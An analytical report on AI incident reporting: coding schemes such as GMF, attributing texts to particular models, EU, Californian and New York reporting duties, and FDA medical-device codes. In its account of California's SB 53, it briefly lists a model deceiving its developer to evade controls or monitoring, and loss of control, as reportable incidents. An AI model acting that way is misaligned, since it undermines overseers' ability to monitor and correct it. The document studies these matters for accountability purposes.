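GMF's use of past incidents risks circular reasoning. If one coder marks a translation failure as potential "Distributional Bias" on general grounds, the next coder may retrieve that incident and add the same label because of it. By the tenth incident there would be nine precedents, all based on the first coder's hunch, and nobody would have examined any of the systems. An editor probably copied the tool named in the Newfoundland entry on Deloitte from the Australian case, which suggests that a single precedent can be enough to influence a later entry.

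Past cases are good evidence when someone has confirmed their causes. A doctor who knows what caused a hundred similar rashes has reason to suspect the same cause in the next patient. Coders go wrong when they treat unconfirmed labels as equally good evidence. They could avoid this by searching only for incidents whose causes an investigation had established, but they would find very few.

Pittaras and McGregor treat disagreement among coders as a sign that an incident is hard to diagnose, but they also plan to show new coders the labels that others have chosen. People tend to converge once they have seen each other's answers, so the incident would look better understood without any new evidence. Each coder should at least record a judgement before seeing the others' labels.

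GMF also directs coders to look for a technical failure, though incidents often don't involve one. Whoever made the photograph of a burning truck in Manila, for example, probably got the picture they wanted. Paeth and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty with deepfakes and other misuse, and their answer is to leave such incidents out of GMF. That would exclude a large part of the database. The AI Incident Database's page on MIT's risk categories lists 283 incidents under malicious actors and misuse, and 261 under system safety, failures and limitations. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) examined 499 reported incidents and found that use-related issues had caused most of them.

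A coder who applies GMF to misuse anyway can label a capability a failure. Coders recorded "Misinformation Generation Hazard" as a known technical failure in 36 incidents. A system without safeguards against hoaxes is sometimes badly designed, but deciding this means judging what the developer ought to have prevented, so it concerns fault as well as cause.

Confidence labels also complicate counting. The database lists "Distributional Bias" as a known failure in 39 incidents and a potential one in 25. A researcher could report 64 cases by adding the two, or 39 by ignoring the potential labels. If "almost certainly" (known) meant 95% and "probably" (potential) meant 60%, the expected number would be about 52, but GMF doesn't give these words numerical values. The database's overview of taxonomies mentions only the known fields, so a reader who starts there may not learn that the potential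 fields exist.

Researchers could check the labels against causes that come to light later. If 60% of "potential" labels proved correct, researchers could weight them accordingly. Pittaras and McGregor did not report such a check, and few incidents have a confirmed cause.

### Identifying a model from its output

GMF coders infer a type of technology. Other researchers try to identify the particular model from its fingerprint, a pattern in its wording, formatting or behaviour that distinguishes it from other models. If this worked well enough, an editor could record the developer without waiting for the company to disclose it.

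Inference works best when the investigator can question the system, which *Say Shibboleth* (2026) calls active fingerprinting. LLMmap, a 2025 tool, sends eight prepared questions and compares the answers with those of known models. According to *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026), LLMmap distinguished 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy. An editor could try this on a shop's chatbot if the shop hadn't changed the model since the incident. Investigators may even be able to question a hacker's AI agent, and *Say Shibboleth* designs decoy services that elicit evidence about the model behind an attack.

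Most incident records start from a finished text or picture, so coders can't query the model that produced it. The usual way to identify the model is to train a classifier on sample outputs from candidate models. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* cites a classifier that told five chat systems apart with 97.1% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. Its accuracy was still 88.9% after the researchers shuffled the words, so much of the difference between the systems lies in their vocabulary.

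Editing a text makes it harder to identify the model that wrote it. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to distinguish eight models from different families, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The classifier identified the correct model for 81% of the original texts, but for 56% after another model had paraphrased them and the researchers had removed formatting, capitals and punctuation. With only 50 words of the altered text, accuracy fell to between 22% and 27%.

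The task matters just as much. In a test on unfamiliar prompts, Modarres and colleagues' classifier correctly identified the model behind about 95% of the arguments and pieces of advice, but only 36% of the rewritten texts and 39% of the summaries of supplied sources, because these tasks leave a model little freedom. When the classifier had to distinguish between two closely related Llama models from Meta, it was right 66% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Deloitte's staff in Australia had given the AI similarly constrained tasks, and the candidate models all came from a single developer, so fingerprinting the text would have been a poor substitute for the letter.

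New and modified models are also hard to identify. *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) tested a method on unfamiliar kinds of writing by newer versions of the models it had learned, and reached 74.27%. Customers also fine-tune models, which means training them further on their own data. Modarres and colleagues found that applying such an adjustment more strongly made the adapted model easier to tell from the original. A classifier that has learned only the original may therefore fail to recognize adapted versions. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) notes that tracing a model's origins from its outputs is less reliable than using its internals, which outsiders can inspect only if the developer has published them.

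All these classifiers choose from a list, so they may pick the nearest match if the true source isn't on it. *Face-trace* (2026) warns of the same danger with generated images. A developer can add an "unknown" option, which prevents overconfident errors according to *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution* (2026), but such methods focus on telling known generators apart. An editor with an anonymous hoax picture has no complete list of candidate generators.

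In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) did not use the list. They asked leading language models to name the source of stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies.

| Model that judged the texts | Correct company, texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Correct company, texts from the other eight | Correct exact model, all texts |
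|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The figures in the first column are far better than a guess from market share would achieve, which weakens the case for a blanket ban on inferring the developer. But they apply only to texts from the three largest companies, and an editor with an anonymous text doesn't know whether it came from one of them. The three best judges attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. Desai and colleagues think this is consistent with reports that Moonshot had trained its models on Claude's outputs. If an editor had 30 anonymous texts by Claude and ten by Kimi K3, one of these judges would credit nearly all 40 to Anthropic, and about a quarter of those attributions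 would be wrong.

It is still very hard to identify exactly which recent model wrote a text. Claude Fable 5.2 named the correct model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. Detecting whether AI was used at all has become easier. In Desai and colleagues' tests, Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of the fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts. On a smaller sample, it recognised AI prose in only 79% of the texts that a model had written or edited from a person's ideas.

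A coder could reasonably use such a result to enter a company as "potential", with the name of the judging model and a copy of the text in the comment. To enter the company as "known", the coder would need other evidence, such as a receipt or a log.

Provenance marks avoid some of these problems because the developer adds them on purpose. *AdaptPrint* (2026) distinguishes such watermarks from fingerprints, which arise from the model's own characteristics. In one common design for text, a secret key divides the vocabulary in half before each word, and the model slightly favours one half. In an unmarked 200-word text, about 100 words would come from the favoured halves. A count of 130 would be more than four standard deviations higher, which would almost never happen by chance.

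A watermark match is strong evidence of which developer made the model, even when the model is too new for any classifier to have been trained on its output. A missing watermark proves little, because the developer may not use one or a thorough paraphrase may have replaced the words that carried it. If detecting the watermark requires a secret key, an editor must usually ask the developer to test the text. Image files can carry a signed label instead, but a screenshot doesn't copy the label.

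## The view that companies should be obliged to report the cause

Supporters of the third view want the law to make developers and deployers report what happened in an incident and why. The developer has the logs and version records, and the deployer knows what its staff did with the output. A developer can refuse an editor's request to test a text for a watermark, and the law would take away that choice. Editors would not have to infer the cause from the known weaknesses of similar systems, or guess the model from the text's prose style.

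### CSET's proposal

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) makes the fullest case for such a duty. The paper, by two researchers at CSET, the Georgetown centre that produced the AI Harm Taxonomy, proposes three reporting channels. Companies would have to report certain incidents to an outside body such as a government agency. They could report others voluntarily, and members of the public could report harm they had suffered or seen.

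The evidence comes from older industries. In American healthcare, voluntary reporting missed incidents, and the states adopted a common list of serious events in different ways, so nobody could combine their figures. Dixon and Frase therefore want one authority to set a minimum set of questions for every sector. They also cite evidence that mandatory reporting is associated with higher reporting rates and fewer adverse events, though places that adopt it may already take safety more seriously. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviewed nine safety-critical industries in the United States and found that eight had reporting systems beyond independent databases.

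In a follow-up paper, *AI Incidents*, Dixon and Frase (2025) found that the public databases usually name systems and deployers but contain few technical details, probably because developers often don't publish them. Dixon and Frase propose that companies identify the provider, operator and deployer, and attach a model card (a summary of a model's design, intended use, training and evaluation), a similar card for the whole system, and a datasheet on the training data.

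These documents would fill many of the blank developer fields in public databases but would do less to establish causes. A model card describes a model in general and doesn't include the exchange that led to the harm. An engineer with the card for Facebook's translation system might have learned that the system was trained on little Palestinian Arabic, but not why it translated "good morning" as "attack them". In their 2024 paper, Dixon and Frase suggested something like a flight recorder that would save a snapshot of the model's technical data during an incident. They expected companies to worry about trade secrets and security. Users have reason to worry too, since Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can recover sensitive information even from logs with the names removed.

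The company behind an AI system is often easier to identify than the cause of an incident. According to Dixon and Frase, by 2023 the US road-safety regulator had reports of more than 736 crashes linked to Tesla's Autopilot. The system's maker was known, but for each crash someone still had to find out whether the software had misjudged the road, the driver had stopped paying attention, or both.

### How reporting forms deal with cause

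The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) is a draft form for the reports that Article 73 of the AI Act requires. The OECD has published 29 criteria for describing an incident, which it offers as a common framework and not as a legal duty. The two differ from each other and from CSET's proposal in what they require about cause:

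| Form | Information about cause | Information about the system |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | "Likely causality" at first, possible root causes in the final report | Product name, EU registration number, serial number, software version |
| OECD, as described by Sidhu and colleagues | Direct cause or contributing factor, with categories such as overreliance, misuse and human error | Context of use, degree of autonomy, any other AI systems involved |
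| Dixon and Frase | Technical factors and other factors, listed separately | System card, model card and datasheet |

Companies could easily exploit the OECD's seemingly useful distinction between a direct cause and a contributing factor. In the earlier example of the pharmacist who handed over a mistranslated label without checking it, the direct cause could be the translation program, where the error originated, or the pharmacist, who acted last before the harm. The developer would probably call its program a contributing factor, while the pharmacy would probably call it the direct cause. Unless the form defines "direct", their answers may reflect their interests more than what happened.

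Dixon and Frase separate technical factors from other factors partly to distinguish unintentional from intentional harm. But they count data poisoning, in which someone deliberately corrupts training data, as technical, and weak governance, which is seldom deliberate, as non-technical. Asking about intent separately would work better.

A more basic gap in the Commission's form is that it has no field for the general-purpose model inside a product or for the company that built that model, so a company could fill in every box without naming the language model. The form does have a field called "Model", but the fields around it are for the product's name, catalogue number and serial number, so "Model" apparently means a product model, as it would for a washing machine.

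### Who must report, and how soon

Article 73 applies to the "provider" of a high-risk AI system, which is roughly the developer of the finished product. "High-risk" is a legal category for uses that threaten health, safety or fundamental rights, such as identifying people remotely by their faces. The provider must report a serious incident to a national authority. As Sidhu and colleagues set out, an incident is serious if the system "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four outcomes:

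- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The deadline is two days for critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for anything else. The provider can report before it has proof of the cause, because the text published by artificialintelligenceact.eu requires only "the reasonable likelihood" of a link between the system and the incident. This standard is much like GMF's "potential" label, except that the person judging the likelihood can inspect the system.

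Article 55 separately requires companies that make general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most powerful models, to report serious incidents and the measures they take in response. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, notes that the Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025. The form follows Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

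California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems, and does not depend on how a customer uses the model. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds of incident:

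- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these covers an event before any harm has occurred. The definitions of the other three include a causal claim, so the developer must judge what caused the harm before it knows whether it has to report. A developer that sincerely doubts the link can leave the harm unreported, and the public will never learn of the possible link.

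An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act set much higher thresholds, such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or a billion dollars in damage. The final version adopts California's definition. That definition would not cover most entries in the public databases. The Palm Springs bombing, for example, involved no stolen weights, loss of control or deception by a model. It would count only if a single bombing qualified as a catastrophic risk, which is unlikely.

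### What Europe's rules require in December 2026

Digital Policy Alert lists the reporting duty for high-risk systems as in force since 2 August 2026, but in practice the duty probably doesn't apply to anything yet.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act in July 2026. It kept the reporting duty in Article 73 but postponed the main rules on high-risk systems. These now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. According to the law firm Steptoe, the amendments don't change the start dates of duties they don't mention, which would include Article 73. But the postponed rules include Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. On the plainest reading, providers can't owe reports on high-risk systems until Article 6 applies, because no system legally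 counts as high-risk before then.

The duty may never apply to many existing systems. Under the amended Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the postponed rules take effect is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company that sells the same hiring software in 2029 as in 2026 might never have to report an incident involving it.

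The European Union did not postpone the reporting duty on makers of general-purpose models, so that duty is more likely than its other one to produce reports now. These makers are the companies best able to identify the model involved in an incident.

### A likely cause first, a root cause later

Companies seldom know the root cause of a failure within days. Dixon and Frase describe how cybersecurity rules for American federal agencies dealt with this. The rules gave agencies one hour to notify the authorities of an incident and moved root-cause analysis to the end of the process so that response teams would learn of incidents sooner. The European Commission similarly allows initial, follow-up and final reports.

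Suppose a supermarket chain sorts job applications with software from a small supplier, which runs it on a language model from a larger company. On Monday a manager notices that the software has rejected every applicant over 50 since Friday. Assume that the software is legally high-risk and that the rejections breach the applicants' right to equal treatment. The supplier could report in three stages:

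1. In the initial report, it describes the rejections and their likely cause. It switched to a newer language model on Friday, so it names the switch. It also lists the investigations it still plans and the date of its next report.
2. In a follow-up, it gives preliminary results. It has run the weekend's applications through the old model, which accepted many of the older applicants.
3. In the final report, it gives its conclusion. The new model treated an early graduation date as a sign of outdated skills, and the supermarket had turned off human review the month before.

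The main advantage of this view is that the supplier can test the cause directly. In the second stage, it runs the old model on the same applications to see whether the rejections would have happened without the switch. A coder working from a newspaper article could only guess that the model was biased against older people, as language models sometimes are.

Staged reporting also creates a risk that the editor of a public record will copy the initial report, never return to it, and so present a first guess as the company's finding. The record should therefore give the report's stage and date. Deloitte's letter of 2 September 2025 was a kind of initial report, and the firm withdrew one of the letter's statements ten days later.

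Even a final report may not establish the cause. In the Commission's form, the provider evaluates "possible root causes", so it can list several without choosing between them. It may also conclude that the incident was not reportable, if it explains why. Sidhu and colleagues warn that open-ended questions without enough guidance may produce uninformative reports unless a formal investigation follows. A fixed list would make the answers easier to compare, but a hurried employee might choose an option without much thought. The best form would probably combine a short list with a required explanation of the evidence for each choice.

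### When the deployer doesn't know the model

In the hiring example, the supermarket may not know which language model its supplier uses, but it can still report the product's name, the version shown on the screen, the applications and results, its own settings, and whether anyone reviewed the rejections. The exact time of each rejection may be the most useful item, because a supplier that kept logs can use it to look up which model handled the request.

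The Commission's form allows a deployer to submit a report, although Article 73 requires the provider to do so. A deployer that doesn't know something should say who might, for example by writing "Not known to us, supplier may know" instead of just "unknown", so that the regulator knows whom to ask next. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that reporters could mark dates as known, estimated or unknown. The same labels would work for the model's name and version.

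The supplier may not know the full cause either. It may know the name of the model it rents, but not whether the larger company changed the model behind that name on Friday. Only the larger company can check, and different rules determine whether it must report.

Europe's division of supervision makes this harder. Under the amended AI Act, the provider generally reports to the European AI Office, part of the Commission, if the same company or group develops both the model and the system. In the hiring example, two unrelated companies develop them, so the supplier would report to a national authority. But only the Commission supervises general-purpose models. So when the model is hardest to identify, the report goes to an authority that doesn't supervise the company most likely to know. The European Union requires national authorities and the AI Office to cooperate, and the speed of that cooperation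 will matter a good deal.

If the supermarket and the supplier both report, the regulator will have two reports of one incident. One may list the model as unknown and the software as the cause, while the other names the model and lists the lack of human review as the cause. A researcher who counted reports would count the incident twice.

Yet duplicates can be valuable. In a study cited by Wei and Heim, the US aviation regulator's reporting systems captured an estimated 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all the reports in the database and added information to another 7% that had also come from other sources. The solution is to link the reports and keep them all. The Commission's form has a field for the authority's reference number and another for reports already made under other laws. A regulator could use these to create a single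 incident record with both accounts of the cause.

### The incentives of the company that reports

A company that reports the cause of its own failure may face fines, lawsuits and lost customers because of what it writes. It can protect itself without saying anything false. For example, the supplier could write one line about the new model and a page about the supermarket's decision to turn off human review. The same problem arises with medical devices, whose manufacturers report on their own products.

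The Commission's form reduces the company's legal risk by stating that submitting a report is not a conclusion that the system "caused or contributed to" the incident, or that the report is complete or accurate. The person who submits it must still affirm that the information is correct to the best of their knowledge. The disclaimer makes companies more willing to report early, but an editor can't treat a reported cause as an admission. The safest wording in a public record would be "the provider reported X as the likely cause".

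Wei and Heim note that reporting systems rarely both help an industry learn from its mistakes and hold companies responsible for them, because the two goals often require opposite designs. People report more freely when they don't expect punishment. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists both early detection of risks and accountability among the aims of Article 73. A company that expects the authority to use its report against it has a strong incentive to keep the section on cause short.

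Penalties for false statements help only a little. The AI Office can fine a company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. But someone has to discover the problem, and a vague phrase such as "unexpected model behaviour" is hard to disprove. The AI Office can also order a company to keep its data and give access to its systems, which would be a better check on the company's account. Dixon and Frase want an independent agency to examine significant incidents for the same reason.

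### Incidents that no company has to report

Legal thresholds for reporting depend mainly on how much harm occurred, which can be a matter of luck. Dixon and Frase give the example of a self-driving car that runs a stop sign when no other car is at the junction. The same fault could kill someone the next day, and a regulator that hears only about the death loses the chance to find the cause earlier. Dixon and Frase would therefore make near misses reportable too. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't include near misses.

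A lower threshold would give companies more forms to complete and officials more to read. Dixon and Frase accept this extra work for near misses, but would exclude hazards, meaning unsafe conditions that haven't yet led to an event. They argue that too many reports about general risks could overwhelm the system. Sidhu and colleagues, however, note the argument that harms which look insignificant individually can be severe in total. For example, thousands of false citations could make research unreliable, even though each one does little damage.

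No reporting threshold will make a deployer file a report if they want to stay hidden. The scammer who posed as Martin Henderson in voice messages won't file one. The developer of the voice tool could perhaps find the account in its logs and report the incident, but only if it learned that the scammer had used its tool. If the scammer ran a downloadable model on a private computer, the developer may have no logs to search.

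Companies also miss failures in their own services. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. This is a good argument for CSET's channel for the public. If a victim sends the voice messages to a regulator, the regulator can show them to developers, who can check whether the recordings came from their tools.

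Confidentiality is the other limit, and perhaps the most important one for public databases. Under the EU rules, companies send incident reports to authorities. The amended AI Act requires the AI Office to publish its decisions on breaches and binding commitments, including the parties' names, but this requirement doesn't cover incident reports. A regulator could publish a short entry with the product, model, reported cause and stage of the inquiry while still protecting trade secrets.

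### Would Deloitte have had to report?

The firm would almost certainly not have had to report the cause under any of these laws, even if the affair had taken place in Europe, California or New York. Tidying citations and shortening a case summary are unlikely to count as high-risk uses. The known consequences were a partial refund and damage to the firm's reputation. There is no evidence that anyone lost a payment because of an invented book, though a flawed review of welfare penalties arguably harmed claimants' rights indirectly. OpenAI would have had no duty to report either, since false references are far below the threshold for a serious incident or a critical safety incident.

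The affair fits the OECD's criteria better. A reporter could record the AI tools as the direct cause of the false citations, and overreliance or human error as a contributing factor. But the criteria don't require anyone to file a report.

CSET's proposal, by Dixon and Frase, might have covered the Deloitte incident. It includes economic and reputational harm and would require details of the deployer as well as the developer, but it leaves regulators to decide exactly which incidents companies must report. If the regulator had included this type, Deloitte would have had to disclose MyAssist and ChatGPT. If the regulator had also published the report, an editor could have learned about them without a freedom-of-information request.

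Deloitte explained the errors on 2 September, 11 days after the first press enquiry, which would have met the usual 15-day deadline in Europe or California. It was writing to a department with power over its future government work. A government could use that power in advance, through contracts that require a consultancy to keep its prompts, name the models it used and explain any AI error, and that allow the client to publish the explanation.

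## What medical-device coding shows about causes reported by manufacturers

Makers of medical devices have long had a reporting duty like the one that supporters of the third view want for AI. As Babic, Cohen and colleagues explain in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), manufacturers in the United States must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when their devices may have contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again, so the duty covers many near misses, which the EU's AI Act leaves out. The FDA publishes the reports in its MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) database. By August 2024 the FDA had authorised 950 devices that use AI, so MAUDE shows what companies write about the cause of an AI failure when the law requires a report.

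Manufacturers describe the cause in codes as well as in words. The codes come from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators, and the FDA maps its own code numbers to them. According to the consultancy Casus Consulting, European, British and Australian regulators also use them, and European reports of serious incidents must include the codes for device problems.

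### Seven lists of codes

A device report contains a written account of the event and codes from seven lists. In a guide to choosing the codes, IMDRF (2026) expects every report to have at least one code from each list. The lists cover:

- the problem that someone observed with the device (A)
- the type of investigation (B)
- the investigation's findings (C)
- its conclusion about the root cause (D)
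- the patient's signs and symptoms (E)
- the effect on the patient's health or treatment, such as a delayed diagnosis (F)
- the component involved (G).

The scheme's most useful feature is that IMDRF (2020) limits the A codes to what people observed and leaves causes to the later lists. Suppose a device sounds its low-battery alarm and shuts down, although a nurse charged it that morning. The right codes are "Premature Discharge of Battery" and "Unexpected Shutdown". The alarm gets no code because it worked, and nobody has to guess yet why the battery ran down.

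In another of IMDRF's examples, a surgeon removes an implant because its battery ran out too soon. The first report lists the battery as the component. The manufacturer then finds a faulty capacitor drawing too much current, so the final report lists the capacitor, with the conclusion "Cause Traced to Component Failure". GMF, the scheme for inferring technical causes, has no separate list for visible malfunctions, which may be why some of its failure labels explain little.

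The codes also form a hierarchy. "False Positive Result" falls under the broader "Incorrect, Inadequate or Imprecise Result or Readings", and coders choose the most specific term that fits. A researcher who wants all wrong results can count everything under the broader term. Editors of the AI Incident Database have to add a name and a class by hand to get a similar effect.

The line between findings and conclusions is less clear. IMDRF puts the root cause in the conclusion, but according to Emergo by UL, another consultancy, European guidance on periodic safety reports takes it from the findings.

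Only the manufacturer codes the cause of a device problem. According to the FDA's *How to Code an MDR Adverse Event Report*, updated in April 2026, manufacturers must use all seven code lists, but hospitals and importers use only four: the device problem list, the component list and the two health lists. A hospital that suspects the software can describe what it did wrong, but the hospital's part of the form has no code for the cause.

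### Codes for different kinds of unknown

A manufacturer can file a fully coded report even if it knows only the name of the device, because each list has a code for missing information or for a result that isn't available yet. IMDRF points out that without such codes, a reader couldn't tell whether the reporter lacked the information or had overlooked the field. Blank developer fields in the AI Incident Database have this problem.

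The codes also distinguish between reasons for not knowing:

| Code | Meaning | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| B21, C21, D16 | Method, findings or conclusion not available yet | The investigation is unfinished |
| B17 | Device not returned | The manufacturer could not examine it |
| B28 | Device lost on its way back | The user sent it, but it never arrived |
| B29 | Device data not available | The manufacturer cannot get the software, logs or other data it needs |
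| C20 | No findings available | The investigation produced no findings |
| C24 | Malfunction observed without conclusive finding | The fault was real but remains unexplained |
| C1902 | Device problem excluded | Tests ruled out a malfunction |
| D15 | Cause not established | The investigation ended without a root cause |
| D1501 | Cause linked to the device but not traced further | The device was involved, but nobody knows how |
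| D17 | No suitable code available | The coder has a conclusion that the list doesn't cover |

Manufacturers may not use the first three codes in a final report, and the FDA requires a follow-up report from any manufacturer that has used them. A cause therefore can't stay "unknown" in the record just because nobody returned to it.

The codes for finer distinctions came later. IMDRF added D1501 in the fifth edition of the terminology. PMDA, the Japanese regulator, lists B28 and B29 as new terms for the 2025 release, and C1902 was introduced with the release notes from IMDRF (2026).

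Three of IMDRF's examples show why a reader needs more than one of these codes. In the first, a patient's new lens is unstable after cataract surgery, and the hospital doesn't return it. The manufacturer finds nothing unusual in its production records and enters B17, C20 and D15. In the second, a glucose monitor shows 9.0 when a blood test gives 21.0. The monitor isn't returned either, but the manufacturer confirms the fault from the log in the patient's app and enters C24 and D1501. In the third, an implanted defibrillator picks up electrical noise. The manufacturer tests it, finds it normal and enters C1902 and D15.

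The lens and the defibrillator both have the conclusion "Cause Not Established". Yet the manufacturer never examined the lens, while it examined the defibrillator thoroughly and found no fault with it. A count of conclusions alone would not distinguish the two cases.

In one extract of FDA data, updated in September 2026, coders had used "Adverse Event Without Identified Device or Use Problem" 72,988 times, "Insufficient Device Problem Information" 17,981 times, and the code for having no suitable term 15,295 times. A single "unknown" tag would have hidden that the first group was about four times as large as the second, and that the third consisted of cases where the list lacked a suitable term.

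However, the scheme has no equivalent of GMF's "potential" label, and IMDRF's examples code uncertain causes as established. When the arm of a 15-year-old surgical lamp breaks, the manufacturer only suspects worn parts, but the recommended codes include "Cause Traced to Component Failure". A broken bone plate gets the same code, even though the written conclusion is that "the root cause cannot be determined". D15 would have fitted the plate better. Manufacturers are supposed to learn from these examples, so real reports probably contain many suspected causes coded as established ones.

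### Coding a report on an AI chest X-ray tool

IMDRF's guide includes an illustrative case in which a hospital uses AI software to look for pneumonia in chest X-rays and move suspected cases up the review queue. The software fails to flag a 73-year-old with chronic lung disease, whose diagnosis and treatment are delayed. The patient gets much worse and goes into intensive care.

IMDRF gives only the final codes. The first report in this table is a hypothetical reconstruction from its rules:

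| List | First report | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Device problem | False negative result | False negative result |
| Component | Computer software | Computer software |
| Signs and symptoms | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |
| Health impact | Misdiagnosis, delayed diagnosis and treatment, worsening illness | The same |
| Type of investigation | Not yet determined | Review of event logs, analysis of information from the hospital |
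| Findings | Results pending | AI training or validation problem identified |
| Conclusion | Not yet available | Cause traced to AI training or validation process |

Between the two, the manufacturer might send a follow-up report that lists the log review but still marks the findings and conclusion as pending. The description of the problem stays the same while the explanation changes.

In the final account, the manufacturer explains that its training data included too few elderly patients with other illnesses. The software had learned to treat certain cloudy patches, common in people with chronic lung disease, as normal. The codes contain none of this detail because IMDRF deliberately keeps the conclusions broad and leaves the rest to the written account.

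The codes also leave out that the problem appeared only in version 2.3, after an update meant to improve the detection of other conditions. The final code would be the same whether or not the previous version flagged the same X-ray. An engineer would want to know, because if it did, withdrawing the update might protect other patients while the company collected better data.

The hospital's part is also missing from the record. The software only changed the order of the queue, so the harm may also have depended on how long an unflagged X-ray had to wait. A shortage of radiologists that day would be a contributing factor, but the manufacturer would learn of it only if the hospital mentioned it.

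With less evidence, the manufacturer would code the same event differently. If the hospital had deleted the logs and the image, the manufacturer could enter B29, C20 and D15. If the manufacturer could reproduce the error but not explain it, C24 and D1501 would fit. Both records would leave the cause unknown, but only the second would give other hospitals a reason to check the software.

### What manufacturers report about AI devices

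Babic and colleagues examined 943 MAUDE reports from 2010 to 2023 that they had linked to 823 AI devices. None of the reports gave the location of the event, and 73% lacked information on whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% of reports on medical devices in general. The date was missing from 32% (21.9% in general) and the reporter's occupation from 30% (12.7% in general).

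This comparison may be weaker evidence about AI than it seems. Two products, a microbe-identification system and a home glucose meter, account for 594 of the 943 reports, so the gaps partly reflect the habits of two manufacturers and their customers. A manufacturer's legal duty doesn't oblige its customers to answer questions. The maker of the glucose meter noted in one report that the user had refused to help with troubleshooting, and in another that the user had never replied.

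MAUDE also labels each event as a malfunction, an injury or a death, and the label is often misleading. Both deaths among the 943 reports involved users of the glucose meter. The company recorded one death as unrelated to the device, and in the other case the family saw no sign that the device had contributed. Under the FDA's rules, a report counts as a death only if the reporter believes that the device caused or may have caused it. IMDRF has a health-impact code, "Death not related to reported adverse event", that lets a manufacturer mention a death without attributing it to the device.

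Babic and colleagues also object to the label "injury" on a report from HeartFlow, whose software analyses heart scans. A patient received a negative result, later suffered serious chest pain and needed urgent treatment. HeartFlow traced the false result to an analyst's mistake rather than the software, so Babic and colleagues consider the label inaccurate. But "injury" is a reasonable description of the outcome, because the patient was harmed whoever made the mistake, and user error is one of the factors that can make an event reportable. The analyst's mistake belongs in the conclusion. A report on the glucose meter is a better example of a wrong label, because it counted as a malfunction even though the user had taken a reading with expired test strips.

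How often the fault lies with the data, the device or the user depends heavily on the definitions. Babic and colleagues mention related research on reports from 2015 to 2021, covering 266 events, which found user errors particularly likely to cause harm. Device problems made up 93% of the events and use problems 7%, but 10 of the 18 use problems harmed a patient, compared with 33 of the 248 device problems.

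The same research attributed 82% of the 266 events to problems with getting data into the device. In 203 of these 218 events the device captured no data at all, usually because of a mechanical or electrical fault such as a scanner arm that moved by itself, so the 82% figure is weak evidence about poor or biased data. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 events. Algorithm errors were the main contributor in only 25. Most reports about "AI devices" therefore concern faults in ordinary machinery that contains AI.

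Manufacturers wrote 241 of the 266 reports, and their interests may affect what they call a user error. Five reports concerned people who had a heart attack while a home heart monitor displayed a normal rhythm. The manufacturer blamed the users because its instructions said that the monitor detects irregular rhythms, not heart attacks. One user had delayed seeking help because of the reading.

IMDRF has two conclusion codes that might fit such a case, "Failure to Follow Instructions" and "Reasonably Foreseeable Misuse". Its examples don't make it easy to choose between them. A patient who breaks a hip implant while playing sport gets the first code, and a patient who breaks a bone plate by putting too much weight on it gets the second. Perhaps the difference is that the first patient ignored the manufacturer's instructions and the second ignored a surgeon's, but IMDRF doesn't explain it.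 A manufacturer that is free to choose will probably prefer "Failure to Follow Instructions", because the other code suggests that it could have foreseen the problem.

Even the number of reports is uncertain. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 489 adverse events for 36 of 691 devices, about half the total Babic and colleagues found for a different set of devices. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* describes a search of MAUDE by manufacturer and device name, which can miss reports that use a variant name. The study then sorted the results into IMDRF's 27 main problem categories, one of which covers software and AI. The missed pneumonia would not appear in the software and AI category because IMDRF codes it as a false negative, which belongs to a different category.

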